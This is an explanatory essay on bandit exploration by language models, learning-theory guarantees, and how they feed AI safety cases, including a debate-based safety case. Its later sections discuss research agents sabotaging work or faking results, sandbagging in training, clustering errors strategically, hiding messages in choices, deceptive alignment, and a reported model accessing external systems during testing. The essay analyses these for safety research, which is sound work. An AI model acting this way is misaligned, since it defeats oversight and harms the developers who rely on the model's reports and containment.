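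*Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?* (Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues, 2024) tested whether language models explore without special training. In its main task, one of five buttons paid out 60% of the time and the others 40%. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 chose buttons for 100 rounds, with 10 or 20 runs per setting. The 32 prompts varied in the story, the hints, the format of the history and whether the model reasoned in writing first.

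The models usually failed because they never pressed the best button again after a few unlucky results from it. Krishnamurthy and colleagues call a run a suffix failure if the best button goes unused from some round to the end. With the most basic prompt, GPT-4 had suffix failures in more than 60% of 20 runs of 500 rounds each. Extra rounds can't repair such a run, because the model gets no new evidence about a button it doesn't press. If the 60% rate persisted over the owner's million decisions, expected regret would be about 120,000, compared with UCB1's bound of about 2,200 for these buttons.

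A short test can hide this failure. Over 100 rounds, GPT-4 with the basic prompt had a higher median reward than UCB, although half of its ten runs had abandoned the best button by the midpoint, compared with 2% of UCB's runs. The runs that happened to settle on the best button early did very well, and 100 rounds were too few for the others to fall far behind. With a few other prompts, GPT-4 had the opposite fault, pressing all the buttons about equally often and never using what it had found out.

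The only combination that worked was GPT-4 with a hint to explore, a table of plays and averages for each button, and a reminder to reason step by step. It had a suffix failure in about one in 40 runs of 200 rounds. With the raw list of results instead of the table, the rate rose to about one in eight.

These models are from 2023, and the finding is now mainly of historical interest. Counting suffix failures is still useful because it reveals a problem long before average reward does.

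### Newer models and misleading names

Austin, Suleman and Cheung (2026), in *Semantic Bandits*, gave three newer models a prompt based on the one that had worked for GPT-4. The options paid 75, 50 and 25, without noise in the results below, so one try of each was enough to find the best. The table shows regret as a share of the maximum, averaged over ten runs, where 1 means choosing the worst option every time. UCB1 scored 0.15, which is the regret from trying each option once in a ten-turn run.

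| Model | Random strings as names | "Highest" names the best option | "Highest" names the worst option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.16 | 0.00 | 0.79 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 0.29 | 0.04 | 0.79 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.27 |

When the options had meaningless names, Qwen3 and Gemini did as well as UCB1. When the names were misleading, Qwen3 and OLMo mostly chose the option called "Highest" and never detected that the others had higher rewards. In a version about recommending clothes, OLMo's regret reached 1.00. Gemini was much steadier, but its regret rose to 0.56 when the clothing labels suggested the wrong item. None of the three is a flagship model, and the test had only ten noise-free turns, so the results may not hold for flagship models or over a million noisy decisions.

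Relying on names can be reasonable, because it acts as a strong prior that saves exploration when the names are informative. On these figures, Qwen3 beats UCB1 on average as long as the names are misleading in fewer than about one in five tasks. But UCB1's guarantee holds whatever the machines are called, while the model's regret depends heavily on their names.

The sign of the rewards matters too. Subtracting 100 from every payout doesn't change the gaps between arms, so the regret of any given choice stays the same. Yet Austin and colleagues found that the models explored far more with negative rewards and relied less on the names. An environment class for a language model would therefore have to specify the wording and the units as well as the payout rates, and no standard bandit theorem does so.

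A larger model doesn't always have lower regret. In *TextBandit* (2025), which tested four small models on bandits described in words, Qwen3-4B reduced its regret quickly while the larger Qwen3-8B kept a high regret throughout. *DORA Explorer* (2026) still used UCB and Thompson sampling as the target for untrained language models. Those algorithms choose directly among the options, whereas a language model may write an answer that doesn't match any of them.

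### Models trained to explore

Training can teach a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, to explore. Krishnamurthy and colleagues describe work in which researchers train transformers from scratch on records of runs by a learning algorithm or an expert. Theorems by Lee and others, and later by Lin and others, justify this approach and show that such networks can implement Thompson sampling and UCB. The theorems take a Bayesian view, with tasks that come from a distribution, so how a network performs on tasks unlike its training tasks is a separate question. They also depend on this special training and don't cover a general-purpose language model trained in the ordinary way.

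That a network can implement UCB does not establish that a particular network does. An owner would need to know how closely it follows the algorithm, and a simple calculation shows how close is close enough. Let the network depart from UCB1's choice with probability ε at each play, on the histories that UCB1 itself would produce. Over T plays, the chance that it ever departs is at most Tε. If it does, the worst outcome on the 60% and 50% machines is the full loss of 100,000. So

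Expected regret of the network ≤ expected regret of UCB1 + Tε × 100,000

To keep the extra term below 1,000 over a million plays, ε has to be below one in 100 million. This calculation is pessimistic, since a single play that differs from UCB1's loses only 0.1 and a good copy would recover. But after that play, the network's input is a history that UCB1 would not have produced, and its training may not cover such histories. Distribution shift can therefore affect a network that imitates a learner, as it does the frozen robot.

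Newer work takes a similar approach to training existing language models. *When Greedy Wins* (2025) compares models trained to imitate UCB's choices with models trained on bandits by reinforcement learning, and tests both on bandits that differ from those in training. It also tracks suffix failures, as Krishnamurthy and colleagues did, which matter more than average performance to an owner who has only one run.

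### Evidence for a frozen model

Once the weights stop changing, some parts of a regret guarantee survive and others need a substitute:

| Part of the guarantee | Does it carry over? | What the owner needs instead or as well |
|---|---|---|
| Average error on new cases | Yes, if they are independent draws from the training distribution | A test on fresh cases from the place of deployment |
| Performance in situations that the agent brings about | Only if the task restarts and training scored whole episodes | Complete trial runs by the agent itself |
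| Losses that shrink with experience | Only if the model keeps its history and explores | Repeated long runs, with a count of suffix failures |
| The same limit for every world in the class | No | Tests with changed names, units and instructions, or a separate exploration algorithm |

Freezing has one real advantage, which is that the system the owner tests is the system that will run. For a model that sorts invoices, this makes a direct test better evidence than any regret theorem. If a frozen model gets 3% of 10,000 fresh invoices wrong, its true error rate is at most about 4.2% with 95% confidence, however it was trained. The test relies on the same two conditions as the conversion, so the owner has to repeat it when the invoices change. (Continued training can also keep a bound valid, which matters for safety cases.)

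Testing exploration takes far more model calls, because each run counts as only one observation. One suffix failure in 40 runs, GPT-4's best result, is consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 11%. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1% takes about 300 runs without a failure. If each run had a million decisions, that would be 300 million calls. Shorter runs need fewer calls but reveal only early failures. Checking single decisions can't replace whole runs either. Krishnamurthy and colleagues found that, with GPT-3.5, some prompts that failed over whole runs looked reasonable one decision at a time.

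An owner can avoid much of this by leaving exploration to a classical algorithm. The language model proposes ten fixed options, and UCB1 chooses among them. If the payouts fit UCB1's assumptions, its limit of about 32,000 for ten machines then applies regardless of the model's habits. A model can also supply estimates to an exploration algorithm. *When Do We Need LLMs?* (2026) reports that one such method, which estimates the values of all the options together, had the lowest regret among the methods compared on two tasks where the reward depends on language.

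Guarantees for mixed systems of the second kind are scarce. *A Component-Based Survey of Interactions between Large Language Models and Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) found only a small number of papers that focus on strong regret guarantees, and in one of them the bound depends heavily on how accurate the model's prior knowledge is. The UCB1 arrangement is also limited because it measures regret against the best of the model's ten proposals, so if all ten are bad, the algorithm will reliably find the least bad one.

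## Using a learning guarantee in a safety case

A learning theorem can support one claim in a safety case, the structured argument that a system is safe enough in its setting. Other evidence must show that the theorem's assumptions hold and support the parts of the argument that the theorem doesn't cover. An asymptotic guarantee doesn't bound how long convergence takes, but this matters less if the system converges before deployment, while developers can still monitor it and wait.

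### A limit in the resources of training

In 2025 AISI's alignment team proposed building safety cases around what it calls asymptotic guarantees, which are proofs that a training process will give a system some property, such as honesty, if the process has enough good human data, training time and network capacity. The proof doesn't establish how much is enough.

In *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases*, Pfau (2025) described a middle ground between testing alone, which cannot cover every case, and full verification, which would mean proving that a model obeys a specification on every possible input and seems too hard. Pfau's team wants to prove that a training method produces a safe model once it has converged, and then collect evidence that a particular training run did converge. The team acknowledged that safety cases of this kind were still far off.

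An asymptotic guarantee is more useful to a deployer when it applies to training instead of deployment. The player who wastes a billion plays loses money on each one, but a model in training can give a billion bad answers before anyone relies on it. Developers then need to show only that this one training run has converged.

It is difficult to tell from a reward curve whether an agent has finished learning. An agent that tries the codes of a six-digit safe in order may earn nothing for 900,000 steps, and during that time its reward curve is as flat as that of an agent with nothing left to learn.

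### A safety case built on debate

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of an AI agent that does AI research inside an AI company and might sabotage the work, for instance by faking results. The agent works in a data centre with no outside connection. Developers send it a question, let it run for perhaps 12 hours, receive something like a research paper, and reset the data centre.

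The developers train the agent through debate. Two AI debaters argue over an answer, a model that imitates human judges decides who won, and the winner gets the reward. The debaters keep narrowing the dispute to smaller and smaller sub-claims, so the judge only has to rule on the last one. If honest answers win, training should make the model honest even on questions that people can't judge directly.

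The safety case makes four claims:

1. Training has brought the debaters close to an equilibrium, where neither could do better by changing its policy.
2. At any such equilibrium, the model is wrong in at most a small share ε′ of cases.
3. If training continues during deployment, the share of errors stays below a slightly higher limit ε.
4. An agent with that error rate cannot cause an unacceptable outcome.

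The evidence for convergence is weak. Developers can check that further training brings little improvement. Fast methods also exist for finding equilibria in some games small enough to write out as a table, but debate is not one of them, and Buhl and colleagues warn that the constants or exponents for debate may be bad. The convergence claim also assumes that the model does not deliberately underperform in training, which nobody yet knows how to guarantee.

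Nobody can check the answers directly, so the limit on errors at equilibrium has to be proved indirectly. Buhl and colleagues imagine a process that lays out every argument and counterargument and has a judge rule on each line of dispute. If every claim had 10 sub-claims and the dispute went 10 levels deep, this would take 10 billion rulings, whereas a debate follows a single line. The proof has to show that debate gives almost the same answers as the full process, and other evidence has to show that those answers are mostly true.

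Debate can depart from the full process if a dishonest debater makes an argument whose flaw neither side can find with a realistic amount of computation. A newer version of debate aims to make such arguments lose. It works only if small changes in the debaters' probability estimates don't change the final answer, and Buhl and colleagues do not yet know how to show that this condition holds. When it fails, the protocol is safe but not useful, because it gives no answer.

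Whether the answers are true depends on the judges. Their random mistakes should average out over training, but the model would learn to exploit any bias they share.

### Low stakes and repeated retraining

A limit on errors during training, like online-to-batch conversion, may fail when the questions change. Buhl and colleagues therefore continue training during deployment. Every answer and action goes to debate, and developers retrain the model every k steps.

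This relies on an argument in Christiano's *Low-Stakes Alignment* (2021). He calls a situation low-stakes if we care very little about any small number of decisions, and only about average behaviour over periods much longer than retraining takes. When the inputs change, the system may do badly for a while, but it adapts before the total losses become large. In a high-stakes situation, a few bad decisions can do serious harm.

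To make this precise, Christiano considers the loss from a single decision, assuming that the AI behaves as an aligned system at every later step. Let ρ be the most that any one decision can lose in this sense, and k the number of steps before the system can learn from it. The argument for a regret bound goes as follows:

1. Start with a system that makes aligned decisions throughout.
2. Replace its first decision with the real system's decision, then its second, and so on. Each replacement adds the loss from one decision.
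3. After the last replacement, the total is the real system's regret. It is therefore a sum of single-decision losses.
4. A learner that trains on these losses can keep their sum to the order of ρ × k × √T over T steps.

The last step has been proved only for convex losses, which neural networks don't have. Christiano expects a similar bound to hold for neural networks, on heuristic grounds. He also assumes a perfect training objective, although the consequences of some decisions take years to appear.

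In the test case √T is 1,000. If the unstated constant is 1, the bound comes to:

| Most that one decision can lose (ρ) | Steps before the system learns from it (k) | Bound on regret |
|---|---|---|
| 1 unit | 10 (five minutes) | 10,000 |
| 1 unit | 1,000 (about eight hours) | 1 million |
| 100 units | 10 | 1 million |
| 1 million units (the two buttons) | 1 | 1 billion |

Only the first row is useful to an owner whose agent can earn at most one million. Even an eight-hour cycle would be a big change for today's frozen models.

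Buhl and colleagues add a term of ρ × ε′ × T for the errors that remain after training. If ρ is 1 and the error rate is one in 10,000, this term is 100 units, far less than the 10,000 in the first row. Faster retraining would therefore reduce the bound over this run much more than a lower error rate would.

### One hundred errors

An error rate of one in 10,000 means about 100 errors in a million decisions. If each error loses one unit of reward and the damage is repairable, the owner loses 0.01% of the possible reward. But if each error has a 1% chance of being fatal, the run has a 63% chance of at least one fatal error. So this error rate is acceptable only where each error is small and reversible.

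Buhl and colleagues assume that the agent uses each error to do as much harm as it can, and argue that sabotage would take some minimum number of bad actions within one session, before the reset. Suppose the owner's run consists of 1,000 sessions of 1,000 decisions, with errors falling at random. If sabotage takes three errors in one session, the chance of it happening somewhere in the run is about 14%. If it takes five, the chance is about one in 13,000.

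Standard learning theory treats the remaining errors as scattered at random over the data, but a capable model might choose strategically where its errors fall. AISI's alignment team warned that this is the worst case for safety. For example, an agent could take 100 bad actions in one of every 1,000 sessions, on average, and behave perfectly in the rest. If each session has 1,000 actions, its average error rate is still one in 10,000, yet a run of 1,000 sessions has a 63% chance of containing at least one bad session. Resetting the data centre doesn't prevent this, because the sessions don't need to coordinate. Continued training helps only if debate catches the bad actions and the model learns from them before the session ends.

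The safety case needs a limit on errors within each session, as well as on average. Buhl and colleagues also require a paper to pass several separate debates before it is accepted. If each debate missed a false paper 10% of the time, independently of the others, five would all miss it once in 100,000 cases. But if the paper exploits a weakness that all the judges share, five debates may be no better than one.

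A model can also do harm without making any errors. UK AISI's *Evaluation and Guarantees in Reinforcement Learning* notes that many tasks have several correct solutions, and a misaligned model could pick those that leave openings for later attacks or carry hidden messages. If each of a million decisions offers two equally good options, the choices can encode 125 kilobytes of information. Pfau gives the example of a research assistant that gives only reasonable answers but steers its users away from one line of research. Christiano warned that a low-stakes world could deteriorate through thousands of changes too small for people to understand. Pfau suggests training models so that their choice among good solutions looks random to a given class of tests, but this is still a research problem.

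### When one error is too many

Continued training cannot help after an error that kills everyone or cannot be repaired. *Learning with Catastrophes* (Christiano, 2016) defines a catastrophe as an event so bad that we are unwilling to let it happen even once. It proposes measuring a learner by two numbers, its probability of catastrophe and its reward if none occurs.

During training, the learner can query a judge about whether a given sequence of observations and actions is catastrophic, including sequences that developers invent. It can't do this during real use, unlike agents that can get help from a mentor. Before each real episode, developers would search every possible environment for one in which the agent causes a catastrophe, penalise the agent for it, and search again. If some policy is safe in every possible environment and the agent is a competent learner, this process ends after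 a limited number of corrections.

The search is impractical because an episode of 100 observations with 10 possibilities each has 10^100 possible sequences. A practical version replaces the search with an adversary, a second AI that tries to find situations in which the agent fails. Christiano thought that this could not work on its own, because the agent may face a real situation that the adversary missed.

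Random testing is also too slow. To keep the chance of catastrophe below 1% over the owner's run, the chance per decision has to be below about one in 100 million. Establishing that with 95% confidence would take about 300 million trials without a catastrophe. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* considers how to estimate probabilities this small for a given model and distribution of inputs. Even a good estimate would apply only to that distribution.

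Buhl and colleagues accept that their safety case fails when the stakes are high. Apart from AISI's idea of training on candidate actions, they offer the hope that the worst errors will be the easiest for judges to notice.

### The first critical try

Some researchers think that aligning a very capable AI is a high-stakes problem in the strictest sense. In *AGI Ruin* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2022), Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that alignment has to work on the "first critical try", the first time a system is intelligent enough to kill everyone if it is misaligned. Developers can learn from weaker systems beforehand, but they cannot correct a failure that kills them.

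This would defeat continued training as a safeguard. Yudkowsky adds that developers can't train a system on lethal mistakes, so alignment learned in safe conditions has to carry over to dangerous ones. Some problems may also appear only at high capability, such as a model deliberately appearing aligned to deceive its programmers.

In *Where I Agree and Disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) accepted that the first critical try has to succeed but denied that developers can learn little before it. They can study deception and other failures in weaker models, and they can keep training as models gradually become more intelligent, so no single step needs to be drastic. He thought the greater difficulty was institutional, because companies can build valuable products without solving alignment, so nothing forces them to solve it in time.

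Carlsmith (2024), in *On First Critical Tries in AI Alignment*, pointed out that people take critical tries all the time. Someone who sips from a new bottle of water can't learn from the mistake if the water contains deadly poison, but the risk is tiny. The moon landing succeeded because engineers had learned enough in similar, safer conditions. He also argued that developers may be able to avoid some critical tries, for example by ensuring that no single AI could take over even if it tried, though it would be harder to rule out a takeover by many AIs acting together.

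These replies make a convincing case that earlier evidence is worth something, but they don't establish how much of it carries over, which a safety case would have to show. Gradual training also requires someone to notice when the stakes change. Buhl and colleagues point out that continued training may itself make the agent more capable, so that it needs fewer bad actions to sabotage its work. A training schedule that was frequent enough in January may then be too infrequent by June, even if the measured error rate is the same.

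Carlsmith makes a similar point about safety cases that rely on an AI being unable to do something. If only that inability prevents a disaster, deployment is a critical try for the claim that the AI is unable to do it, and a low error rate in the agent's ordinary work is no evidence for that claim.

### From commitments to evidence

Buhl and colleagues reported in 2025 that Google DeepMind had committed to producing safety cases for future systems that cross certain capability thresholds, and that Anthropic and OpenAI had committed to similar documents. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, still described the debate about safety cases for frontier AI as nascent. Buhl and colleagues judged that the argument in their own sketch "is not strong with current techniques".

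A safety case can combine the debate argument with other evidence, such as tests of behaviour and studies of the model's internal workings. This helps most when the arguments' errors are unrelated. Two arguments that each have a 10% chance of being wrong then have a 1% chance of both being wrong, but that chance can rise to 10% if they rely on the same assumption. The debate argument itself requires four claims to be true. If each had an independent 90% chance of being true, there would be about a 66% chance that all four were.

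A 2026 incident shows why the claim about harmless errors needs separate evidence. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August that an unreleased OpenAI model had accessed external systems during internal cyber testing. OpenAI tightened its sandboxing, network access and permissions, and paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it strengthened its safeguards.

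In the debate safety case, the low-stakes claim depends on the agent being unable to leave its data centre. If it gets out, a reset no longer undoes what it has done, and the calculation of errors per session no longer applies. Evidence that the agent is contained has to come from security engineering and attempts to break out, because a regret bound takes the possible loss from each decision as given. Pausing training after an escape would stop the process that keeps the error rate within its limit, so a developer relying on this safety case would have to stop using the agent as well.
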